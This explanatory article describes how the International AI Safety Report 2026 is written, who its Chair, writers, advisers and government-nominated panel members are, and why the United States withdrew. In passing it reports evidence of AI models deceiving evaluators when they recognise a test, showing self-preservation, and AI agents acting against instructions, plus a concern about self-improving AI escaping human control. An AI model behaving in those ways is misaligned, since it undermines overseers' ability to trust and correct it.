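# The authors and expert panel of the International AI Safety Report 2026

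## What the report is and how it is written

The *International AI Safety Report* is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform many kinds of task, such as those behind leading chatbots and agents. It covers what these systems can do, the risks they pose and how to manage those risks. It synthesises existing research and makes no policy recommendations. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist in Montreal, chairs the report. The British government commissioned it and employs most of the staff who run it.

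The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to it. Thirty-three of them wrote it under Bengio, and the others, including government nominees, commented on drafts.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The series began at the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. With the support of other countries and the EU, the UK government asked Bengio for a "state of the science" report on the risks of the most advanced AI systems. When the government announced the report's guiding principles in February 2024, it named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, as an inspiration.

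An interim version followed in May 2024, in time for the next summit, in Seoul. Seventy-five experts produced it in about six months. In a closing note to *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) conceded that, because of the rush, the report omitted many important issues or covered them only briefly. He had kept company representatives out of the process to avoid conflicts of interest, but he invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence for the full report.

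That report appeared on 29 January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. The Irish technology news site Silicon Republic, in *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), put the number of experts at 96. The contributor list in Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*, adds the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) as a nominating body, alongside the 30 countries, the EU and the UN.

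A yearly report proved too slow for such a fast-moving field, so the team published two short Key Updates between the full editions, the first in October 2025. The second came out on 25 November and covered technical safeguards and risk management, according to the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025). Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) wrote it while the next full edition was being prepared, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl are the lead writers of both the update and that edition.

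The press release for the second full edition, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), presented the findings as material for discussion at the AI Impact Summit later that month. India had scheduled the summit for 16 to 20 February in New Delhi, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an analysis by the think tank BISI. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio said he did not expect the summit to produce treaties, but that such events help countries coordinate informally.

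### How a draft becomes the report

Work on the 2026 edition started almost as soon as the previous one was published. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), planning ran from February to July 2025, and two leaders of the earlier work, Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, advised the Chair during that time. They stayed on as consultants from July. The main decision on content was to narrow the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio writes that he made this decision after extensive consultation.

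The writing team then drafted the chapters, and outside specialists read the early drafts. The acknowledgements list about 70 informal reviewers, including the economist David Autor and the policy researcher Helen Toner. Many of them probably read these early drafts, though the list does not show who read which draft.

The team then assembled a consolidated draft and sent it to a second round of readers. The Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international organisations, gave technical feedback, as did the Senior Advisers, a group of leading researchers who do not represent governments. Companies and civil society groups also read the draft. The acknowledgements name 30 civil society groups and 18 companies, and the companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. In a large change from 2024, the firms whose products the report assesses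 now see it before publication and can dispute its findings. This brings in knowledge that outsiders lack, but also the conflict of interest that Bengio had first wanted to avoid.

The last step limits that conflict. The writers, chapter leads, lead writers and Chair go through the comments and incorporate them "where appropriate". In the process that Bengio and colleagues describe, no reviewer, whether a company or a government's nominee, can require a change.

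### Who can overrule whom

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short set of principles and procedures, contains the formal rules. They give the Chair "final decision-making authority" over the scope, the choice of writers and the content, including its wording. The panel advises him. It should meet at least twice during the preparation of each report, with the Chair presiding. He and the secretariat try to bring its members to consensus, and he decides if they can't agree.

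Panel members, including government nominees, then see a near-final version. Any who still disagree can have their disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix, but they cannot block a sentence. The Chair appoints the Senior Advisers, and the procedures give them no right to have a dissent noted.

These rules may no longer apply. They cover only the interim and final versions of the first report and were to be reviewed before any later one. They appear on the UK government's web page *International AI Safety Report* (2024), which has an update log that runs to July 2025, by which time planning for the second edition was ending. The log's only change is a new list of panel members. Either the old rules carried over or someone revised them without posting the revision there.

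The 2026 process follows the 2024 rules fairly closely, with one shift in emphasis. Bengio and colleagues write that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" under the Chair's leadership, while the 2024 rules leave the final decision to the Chair alone. The two could conflict if Bengio and his writers disagreed about a passage. Bengio would probably prevail, since the disclaimer at the front of the 2026 edition gives him "ultimate responsibility" for the report.

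The same disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, of any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or of the governments that supported the work. The interim report's version lacked the word "necessarily". Bengio is therefore responsible for a text that may not match his own opinions at every point. The press release describes the report as "backed by" a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. This means that each of them nominated someone to comment on the report, not that each endorsed it.

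### A recorded disagreement

Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, the Irish member of the panel, used the dissent procedure in the interim report. He wrote both notes in its appendix of differing views. In one, he objected that the report's tone was "excessively negative". He granted that the text described the future of AI as undetermined, but thought its language could suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might take the report less seriously as a result.

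He also wanted later editions to assess how generative AI affects the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, and to include regulatory as well as technical remedies. He asked for a discussion of human rights assessments carried out before a system goes into use, and called their absence a significant omission.

The notes did not change the interim report, which printed the objections at the back, but they seem to have had more effect on later versions. Seoighe told Silicon Republic in January 2025 that the team had since dealt with the Irish objections on human rights. By then he also described the report's focus on what could go wrong as its purpose. That is slightly at odds with his complaint about tone, though he could accept a focus on risk and still dislike how a draft handled it. The gain on coverage may not have lasted, since the narrower 2026 edition leaves out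 bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition had covered.

The 2026 table of contents has no section for differing views. That could mean that no panel member still objected at the end, or that any remaining objections went into footnotes, as the procedures allow.

### Britain's role and the question of a home

Ministers have no vote on the text, but Britain plays a large part in publishing and administering the report. The Crown owns the 2026 edition and publishes it under an open licence. The catalogue entry for Bengio (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists a report number belonging to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The secretariat has 14 named staff, nine at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. Under the 2024 procedures, the secretariat advises the Chair on whom to recruit, convenes the panel, collates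 its comments and coordinates the edits. This work gives the civil servants who do it some influence, although Bengio decides the wording.

In January 2025 the UK government (2025) committed to providing the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on "a suitable long-term international home", with Bengio as Chair for that year.

A few months earlier, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) had published the fullest discussion of where that home might be and what was wrong with the existing set-up, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*. Their paper grew out of a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and the Oxford Martin School. They praised the interim report as the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of AI risk, but they also listed its limits. Only a few dozen countries took part, most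 of them high-income. The UK had set the procedures on its own and given the Chair full editorial control. The report's writers relied on published sources and had no way to use classified or proprietary data.

The UK government gives a different account of the procedures, describing them on its January 2025 page as agreed by the Chair and the panel. Both accounts may be accurate. The government published the procedures on the same day that it first listed the panel, so the members may have accepted a text they had little chance to shape.

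Pouget and colleagues did not, however, want governments to control the text. The obvious alternative was the IPCC's method, in which representatives of 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. That wins political support, but a cycle usually takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the IPCC of softening its predictions for the sake of compromise. An AI report on that timetable would describe systems long out of use. Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports. The UN would run a slow, broad one with member states closely involved. A separate body would report on advanced AI at least once a year, with independent academics keeping editorial control. They objected less to the kind of power the Chair held than to the way one government had granted it, temporarily and with too few countries involved. Two of the paper's 24 authors, Kwan Yee Ng and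 Scott Singer, later joined the writing group for the 2026 edition; Ng had already worked on the interim report.

They rated three possible hosts for the faster report: the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD, and the International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies.

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness to disputes | Global inclusiveness |
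|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

None of the three scores well on every criterion. Pouget and colleagues accepted that Britain might have to continue for a while, and it has done so.

The UN half of the plan has moved faster, though not in the form they recommended. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a separate body of 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026, released a preliminary report on 1 July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). As a committee of appointed scientists, the panel is closer to the UN's radiation committee than to the IPCC, and Pouget and colleagues had expected the radiation model to work less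 well for AI. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa. The 2024 paper had suggested that the two reports share experts, among other links, but had also warned that the faster one could lose its independence if they were tied too closely. The UN panel has a date for its next annual report, which according to Mila will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

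Yoshua Bengio stayed on as Chair of the *International AI Safety Report* beyond the 2025 term that the UK government had announced, and delivered the 2026 edition. As of December 2026, neither he nor the government appears to have announced a third edition, a permanent host for the report, or how long he will remain Chair.

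## The chair, the writers and the senior advisers

Yoshua Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal known for his work on deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that underlies today's general-purpose AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for that work with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, as the World Economic Forum noted when it interviewed him. In November 2026, CBS News called him the most cited living scientist in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

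In his essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio admits that he spent years playing down his colleagues' warnings about AI's risks because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. ChatGPT convinced him that the field was much closer than he had assumed to very capable systems that nobody knew how to control. By the time the UK asked him to chair the report, about a year later, reducing those risks had become his main work.

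In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. Fortune (2025) put its first funding at $30 million, from philanthropic donors that included the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. LawZero plans to start with a model that has no goals of its own and only makes honest predictions about how the world works. Developers could then build more capable systems on top of that model or use it as an independent check on AI agents, according to Fortune (2026). Critics doubt that this would work well in practice and think it may come too late, given how fast frontier systems improve and how much it costs to match them. In October 2026 Bengio wrote that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to LawZero that month.

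LawZero gives Bengio a non-commercial stake in the subject he reviews, because donors have more reason to fund safe-by-design AI if they believe that ordinary AI is dangerous. Canada and Germany, which fund LawZero, also each have a nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel, although their money came eight months after the 2026 edition. The contributor lists have disclosed Bengio's affiliation with LawZero since October 2025.

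Bengio also co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel, and he campaigns under his own name. In September 2026 he addressed the UN Security Council after several incidents in which AI agents had acted against their instructions. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* called for licences for frontier AI like those for medicines, aircraft and nuclear power. He also asked for compulsory liability insurance and a shared system for reporting incidents. Developers would have to convince independent experts that a system was safe to train, and then safe to deploy. He rejected the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race.

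Two weeks later, in an essay, he urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. He granted that people who stay have information and resources that outsiders lack, but argued that safety work inside the companies does too little to slow the race. The essay was partly a recruitment pitch, saying that LawZero and similar groups lack time and "people like you". Within days he and Hinton, one of the report's Senior Advisers, joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator, as Nichols reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026).

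### Whether his views colour the report

The report's disclaimer separates the text from the Chair's opinions. The report also makes no policy recommendations, while his speech consisted largely of recommendations. His opinions could still have influenced the text, because a report without recommendations can make the evidence sound more alarming than it is.

Comparing Bengio's own words with the team's on the same subject is a better test. When he launched LawZero, he wrote that frontier models were developing dangerous capabilities and behaviours, including deception, lying and self-preservation. Four months later, the first Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, in *International AI Safety Report 2025*) covered similar evidence in a much cooler tone. The team wrote that a small number of studies had found models that recognised a test and misled the people running it, but that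 most of this evidence came from laboratories and its meaning for real-world use was very uncertain. The update also included more reassuring findings, including that AI had changed overall figures for jobs and wages very little and that models did much worse on realistic work than on benchmarks.

Bengio often says which role he is speaking in. In his February 2026 interview with Transformer, he said he was speaking as a researcher, not as Chair, when he argued that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest. He made the same distinction when he said he didn't know whether anyone would solve the alignment problem (how to make AI reliably pursue the aims that people intend) in time. But he didn't specify a role when he said in the same interview that progress on managing risks lagged behind capabilities, and that it was therefore up to policymakers to act.

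Several contributors see AI quite differently from him. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, is a Senior Adviser, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor is in the writing group. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but which they still count as "normal". It opposes treating AI as something like a separate species.

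In November 2026 they founded a research organisation, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani, another of the report's writers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the effects. They want many kinds of defence against AI risks, with society's resilience at the centre and alignment as only one part. They also argue that some of the industry's strongest critics concentrate on slowing AI down because they share AI chief executives' belief that superintelligence would overcome all such limits. They don't name these critics, but Bengio's recent campaigning comes close to that description.

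Their case is partly empirical. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they first tested whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve, so they treat the result as a finding about the models tested, not a permanent limit.

The two sides are closer on regulation than this suggests. In an online note, Narayanan doubted that Anthropic's chart on the automation of its own work meant an intelligence explosion was near. He argued that delegating tasks to AI is several steps away from AI that improves itself. But he also thought that humans could lose control in a fully closed loop, where AI builds its successors with no people involved. He considered that loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power used.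 Bengio's licensing proposal covers far more than the closed loop, but he too objects to the labs' push towards self-improving AI.

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist, is a Senior Adviser. In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues argued that the field's dominant aim, autonomous systems that outperform people, was unproductive and dangerous. They preferred AI that supports human creativity and cooperation. They also thought the dominant aim tended to concentrate power in an engineering elite, and Bengio too warns about concentrated power. The paper is older than ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what Acemoglu thinks now.

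Kapoor and Bommasani, as writers, had more direct influence than Narayanan and Acemoglu, who could only comment. Bengio's January 2025 edition states that its experts "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

Bengio's opinions seem to have had little effect on how the team words its findings. They could matter more in the choice of topics and people, which the 2024 rules left to him. But the topics don't simply follow his priorities. Concentration of power was one of the three threats he named at the UN, and in February he complained that it gets too little attention. Yet the 2026 edition has no section on market concentration, though the January 2025 edition had one.

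### The people who wrote it

The report's two lead writers are Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Clare worked on it as an independent researcher. Prunkl is a philosopher who studies the ethics of AI and works at Inria, France's national computer science institute.

The three chapter leads under them hold a post that did not exist in 2025. The report has three chapters, on capabilities, risks and risk management, so each lead presumably took one. Maksym Andriushchenko, of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen in Germany, studies how attackers get past the safeguards on language models. Ben Bucknall, at the University of Oxford, works on technical tools for AI governance. Malcolm Murray works on risk management at SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses how AI companies handle risk. All three were ordinary members of the writing group for the October 2025 update.

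The four core writers are Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank; Nestor Maslej of Stanford; Conor McGlynn of Harvard; and Shalaleh Rismani of Mila. Only Fox had worked on the January 2025 edition.

The other 24 writers form the writing group. The largest share work at universities, including Bommasani (Stanford), Stephen Casper (MIT), Cameron Jones (Stony Brook) and Lucia Velasco (Maastricht). Others work at policy organisations. Sam Manning is at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Elizabeth Seger at the British think tank Demos, and Kwan Yee Ng at Concordia AI in Beijing. Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, studies AI governance with a focus on China. Some writers work at specialist research groups, such as Anson Ho at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, and Charlotte Stix at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Two work at British public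 bodies, Vasilios Mavroudis at the Alan Turing Institute and Nicole Wheeler at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. No writer is listed as working for a company that builds frontier models.

Some of the writers are early in their careers. Tiancheng Hu, a PhD student, co-wrote the section on current capabilities, according to the University of Cambridge. Most of the best-known contributors are Senior Advisers, including Hinton, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a Turing Award winner. The advisers also include social scientists, such as Acemoglu and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, and a former member of the European Parliament, Marietje Schaake.

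Susan Leavy of University College Dublin, quoted in the Centre for Digital Policy's *2026 International AI Safety Report* (2026), stressed how fast AI capabilities are growing. She also pointed to how little anyone understands about the effects of relying on AI for thinking or company.

Several institutions have people among both the writers and the senior advisers. Princeton has Kapoor and Narayanan, the Carnegie Endowment has Singer and Jane Munga, Inria has Prunkl and Gaël Varoquaux, and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen has Andriushchenko and Bernhard Schölkopf. Some advisers therefore reviewed a text that their colleagues had helped write.

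### Who stayed and who left

The leadership below the Chair changed completely, and the 2026 edition has no scientific lead. Sören Mindermann was scientific lead and Daniel Privitera lead writer in January 2025, and they had held the same posts on the interim report, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues (2024), *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*. The first Key Update lists each of them as "Interim Lead 2026", as does the second, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), from November 2025. The label probably refers to their part in planning the next edition, since they had become consultants by the time the updates came out.

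The table compares the rest of the team in the two full editions. The writers' column covers the 28 members of the 2025 writing group and all 33 writers of 2026.

| | Writers | Senior Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| In both editions | Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper, Philip Fox, Anson Ho, Sayash Kapoor, Sam Manning, Vasilios Mavroudis, Jessica Newman, Kwan Yee Ng, Girish Sastry, Elizabeth Seger, Lucia Velasco, Nicole Wheeler (13) | Alondra Nelson, Alvaro Soto, Andrew Yao, Arvind Narayanan, Bernhard Schölkopf, Clara Neppel, Daron Acemoglu, Fredrik Heintz, Gaël Varoquaux, Geoffrey Hinton, Gopal Ramchurn, Helen Margetts, Jane Munga, John McDermid, Lee Tiedrich, Marietje Schaake, Nick Jennings, Stuart Russell, Susan Leavy, Teresa Ludermir, Thomas Dietterich, Vidushi Marda, Ya-Qin Zhang (23) |
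| Only in January 2025 | Tamay Besiroglu, Yejin Choi, Ben Garfinkel, Danielle Goldfarb, Hoda Heidari, Leila Khalatbari, Shayne Longpre, Mantas Mazeika, Julian Michael, Chinasa Okolo, Deborah Raji, Theodora Skeadas, Tobin South, Emma Strubell, Florian Tramèr (15) | Olubayo Adekanmbi, David Dalrymple, Edward Felten, Pascale Fung, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, Andreas Krause, Percy Liang, Alice Oh, Dawn Song (9) |
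| Only in February 2026 | Stephen Clare, Carina Prunkl, Maksym Andriushchenko, Ben Bucknall, Malcolm Murray, Nestor Maslej, Conor McGlynn, Shalaleh Rismani, Tom Davidson, Raymond Douglas, David Duvenaud, Usman Gohar, Rose Hadshar, Tiancheng Hu, Cameron Jones, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Richard Moulange, Patricia Paskov, Scott Singer, Charlotte Stix (20) | Vincent Conitzer (1) |

The longest-serving writers were the most likely to leave. Apart from Privitera, 15 people wrote the interim report, and all of them stayed for the January 2025 edition, but only four (Bommasani, Casper, Mavroudis and Ng) were still writing in 2026. Of the 13 people who joined for the January 2025 edition, nine stayed for the 2026 one.

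Of the 20 new members of the writing group, 11 had worked on the October 2025 update, so the new team had more experience than the number of new names suggests. Garfinkel, Skeadas and South left the writing group but are among the informal reviewers thanked in Bengio's 2026 report.

Neither edition states why any of the 15 writers left. For the advisers, the only hints are two notes in the January 2025 list, which say that Adekanmbi advised before taking up a role at the company EqualyzAI, and Fung before joining Meta. These notes show that both had changed jobs by then, but do not state why they left. The other seven advisers have no comparable note.

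All nine were no longer listed by October 2025. Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later, since he is not in either Key Update. Adekanmbi, an earlier adviser from Data Science Nigeria, is no longer listed, which leaves no Senior Adviser listed with an African institution. Munga is listed with the Carnegie Endowment in the United States.

### How many people contributed

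Excluding the secretariat, the January 2025 edition lists 96 contributors, which matches its stated number of experts. The same count gives a smaller number for the 2026 edition, although its stated figure is "over 100 AI experts".

| Group | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | 1 |
| Scientific lead and lead writer (2025), lead writers (2026) | 2 | 2 |
| Chapter leads | – | 3 |
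| Core writers | – | 4 |
| Writing group | 28 | 24 |
| Senior Advisers | 32 | 24 |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 33 | 32 |
| Mindermann and Privitera as consultants | – | 2 |
| Total | 96 | 92 |

The 2026 edition's recommended citation has 93 names. The extra one is Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who was a Senior Adviser in January 2025. He is missing from the 2026 contributor list and from those in both Key Updates. There seems to be no public explanation. The most likely cause is an editing mistake, but it can't have come from simply copying the old list, because the citation omits the other eight advisers who left.

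"Over 100" must therefore come from a wider count. Adding the 14 members of the secretariat would bring the total to 106, and adding the 70 or so informal reviewers instead would bring it to about 160. Either addition would make the phrase true, though the reviewers fit the description "AI experts" better than administrative staff do. Anyone who compares "over 100" with the earlier 96 would think the team had grown, but by the 2025 method it shrank by four.

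## The expert panel nominated by governments, and the absence of the United States

The Expert Advisory Panel had 32 members for the 2026 edition, one each from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. It gives technical feedback. Bengio and colleagues state that it doesn't endorse any particular policy or regulatory approach.

Panel members also share and promote the report's findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's page on the panel. An official can do that without committing a ministry to anything, because the report recommends no policies.

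Some nominees also collect comments from other people. Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish member for the first edition, told Silicon Republic that he had worked as a conduit between the report and Ireland's AI experts, including Barry O'Sullivan, Alan Smeaton and Susan Leavy. Leavy is also a Senior Adviser, so she had two ways to comment on the text. A nominee who knows little about AI can therefore still be useful if experts in their country read the draft.

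### Who sits on the panel

Governments choose their own nominees, and the UK government's 2024 rules set no qualifications for them. Most of the posts below come from the UK government's list, updated on 4 July 2025, so a few may be out of date. The list gives the Korean member the same post as the Nigerian member, evidently by mistake, so the table uses the Korean member's university from the January 2025 edition. The Australian government names Liming Zhu as its representative on the panel.

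Three of the pairings in the table are inferred from the members' names. The author list of Bengio's 2026 edition doesn't give members' countries, and matching the other 29 leaves Jonathan Collas, Aoife McLysaght and Leandro Angelo Aguirre for the seats of France, Ireland and the Philippines.

| Nominating body | Member | Post | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Liming Zhu | Research Director, Data61, CSIRO | Researcher |
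| Brazil | André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho | Professor, University of São Paulo | Researcher |
| Canada | Mona Nemer | Chief Science Advisor of Canada | Official |
| Chile | Raquel Pezoa | Academic, Federico Santa María Technical University | Researcher |
| China | Yi Zeng | Professor, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Researcher |
| EU | Juha Heikkilä | Adviser for AI, European AI Office | Official |
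| France | Jonathan Collas (probably) | – | – |
| Germany | Antonio Krüger | CEO, German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence | Researcher |
| India | Balaraman Ravindran | Professor, Indian Institute of Technology Madras | Researcher |
| Indonesia | Hammam Riza | President, KORIKA | Mixed |
| Ireland | Aoife McLysaght (probably) | – | – |
| Israel | Ziv Katzir | Head of the national AI infrastructure plan, Israel Innovation Authority | Official |
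| Italy | Andrea Monti | Legal expert for the Undersecretary for Digital Transformation | Official |
| Japan | Hiroaki Kitano | Executive Deputy President and CTO, Sony Group | Industry |
| Kenya | Mary Kerema | Deputy Director ICT, information ministry | Official |
| Mexico | José Ramón López Portillo | Managing Director, LobsterTel | Industry |
| Netherlands | Haroon Sheikh | Senior Research Fellow, Scientific Council for Government Policy | Mixed |
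| New Zealand | Gill Jolly | Chief Science Advisor, business ministry | Official |
| Nigeria | Olubunmi Ajala | Technical Adviser to the communications minister | Official |
| OECD | Audrey Plonk | Deputy Director for Science, Technology and Innovation | Official |
| Philippines | Leandro Angelo Aguirre (probably) | – | – |
| Republic of Korea | Kyoung Mu Lee | Seoul National University | Researcher |
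| Rwanda | Crystal Rugege | Managing Director, Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution | Mixed |
| Saudi Arabia | Fahad Albalawi | Senior AI Advisor, Saudi Authority for Data and AI | Official |
| Singapore | Denise Wong | Assistant Chief Executive, Infocomm Media Development Authority | Official |
| Spain | Nuria Oliver | Director, ELLIS Alicante | Researcher |
| Switzerland | Christian Busch | Deputy Head of Innovation, economics and research department | Official |
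| Türkiye | Ahmet Halit Hatip | Director General of EU and Foreign Relations, industry ministry | Official |
| UAE | Noora AlMalek | Associate Project Manager, government AI office | Official |
| Ukraine | Oleksii Molchanovskyi | Chair, national expert committee on AI | Mixed |
| United Kingdom | Chris Johnson | Chief Scientific Adviser, Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Official |
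| UN | Amandeep Gill | Under-Secretary-General for Digital and Emerging Technologies | Official |

Officials hold 15 of the 32 seats, more than any other group. They range from chief scientists, such as Mona Nemer, to people whose work is mainly legal or diplomatic, such as Andrea Monti and Ahmet Halit Hatip. Chris Johnson works for the British department that published the report.

Eight members are researchers. Some of them work for state institutions, including Yi Zeng at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhu at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, so the distinction between researcher and official is not always clear. The four "mixed" members are even harder to classify. Haroon Sheikh, for example, does research at a council that advises the Dutch government.

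Only two members come from industry, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony and José Ramón López Portillo of LobsterTel. None of the 29 members with a known post works for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Microsoft.

### Changes since January 2025

The panel for Bengio's January 2025 edition of the report had 33 seats. For the 2026 edition, 25 of those seats kept the same member, seven had a new member, and the United States no longer had a seat.

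| Seat | January 2025 | July 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Bronwyn Fox | Vacant | Liming Zhu |
| France | Guillaume Avrin | Guillaume Avrin | Jonathan Collas (probably) |
| Ireland | Ciarán Seoighe | Ciarán Seoighe | Aoife McLysaght (probably) |
| Kenya | Nusu Mwamanzi | Mary Kerema | Mary Kerema |
| OECD | Jerry Sheehan | Audrey Plonk | Audrey Plonk |
| Philippines | Dominic Vincent Ligot | Vacant | Leandro Angelo Aguirre (probably) |
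| UAE | Marwan Alserkal | Noora AlMalek | Noora AlMalek |
| United States | Saif M. Khan | Abby Warren | None |

The panel changed far less than the writing team. The 2024 rules call for a review of the panel's membership after each AI summit, and the Paris summit of February 2025 may have prompted some of the changes that appear in July.

### How the United States left

Both American nominees came from the Department of Commerce. The first edition, published nine days after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, listed Khan, so the Biden administration had almost certainly nominated him. By July 2025, Warren, the department's deputy general counsel for AI and technology, held the seat. The Trump administration therefore seems to have initially kept the seat and replaced the American member.

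The second Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, listed 30 countries on the panel in late November 2025. The 2026 edition lists 29 nominating countries, and the US is not among them. If the November figure was current, the US withdrew in the ten weeks before the 2026 edition was published.

Bengio confirmed the withdrawal when the report came out, saying the US had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment at the time, and as of December 2026 the administration does not appear to have explained the decision.

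"Sign" is a slightly odd word, because panel members don't sign anything under the 2024 procedures. But the 2026 edition lists all 32 panel members among its authors, so Bengio may have meant that the US would not let its nominee be listed.

In the press release on PR Newswire, a country that "backs" the report lets its nominee's name stand on the text and expects that person to promote the findings at home. The US nominated someone but then refused to back the report. The change is also not visible in the release's count of "more than 30 countries and international organisations", which is true of both 32 and 33 nominating bodies.

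The withdrawal probably made little difference to the text. American officials had already commented on drafts, and no panel member can require a change. Nine of the 33 writers and seven of the 24 Senior Advisers are listed at American universities. The withdrawal matters more after publication, because no American official now has the job of promoting the report in the country where most of the leading developers are based. Bengio regretted the lack of American support mainly because he thinks wider agreement is better.

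It is unclear whether the administration disliked the content or was leaving international arrangements in general. It had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. An American objection could have gone into a note of dissent, like Seoighe's, but the 2026 edition has no section for such notes. The lack of one suggests a general retreat, but only weakly, because a government that strongly disliked the text might also have preferred to leave.

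### What the administration has said about international AI bodies

The administration's stated views on other international AI efforts give some idea of what it may have thought of this one. It published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, the same month that Warren appeared on the panel list. According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, the administration used the plan to support joint work by "likeminded nations" but objected that too many international efforts had called for burdensome regulation or for vague codes of conduct at odds with American values. It also objected to Chinese companies' influence on standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

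On 12 February 2026, nine days after the report's publication, the US voted in the UN General Assembly against appointing the members of the UN Scientific Panel. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) quotes the US delegate calling the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. According to the Associated Press account in Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026), the US also opposed the panel because it would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and because it considered the panel's selection "non-transparent".

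The administration's position has since softened a little in practice. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, described the White House as highly sceptical of supranational bodies that try to govern. But he saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cybersecurity, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes, and said the administration had not yet decided how to proceed. The US also sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes this as working-level participation.

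Most of these objections fit the *International AI Safety Report* poorly. It regulates nothing, and the UN has one of the panel's 32 seats. China's nominee, Zeng, has no more power over the wording than anyone else on the panel. The report also has sections on cyberattacks and harmful AI-generated content, two of the subjects on which Helberg was open to cooperation. The administration may still have thought that putting its name on any such document would help the case for international rules. That would explain why it objected to a text without recommendations, but no official has given this reason.

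### How the UN chose its panel

By contrast, the UN filled its Scientific Panel, which Bengio co-chairs, through an open call. The General Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025. The call that autumn drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Two UN agencies and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed the applicants, and Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them.

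The Assembly appointed all 40 members in a single vote, held only because the United States requested it. The result was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. Ukraine supported the panel itself but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, because of his links to Russian institutions. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists him as a managing director at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank.

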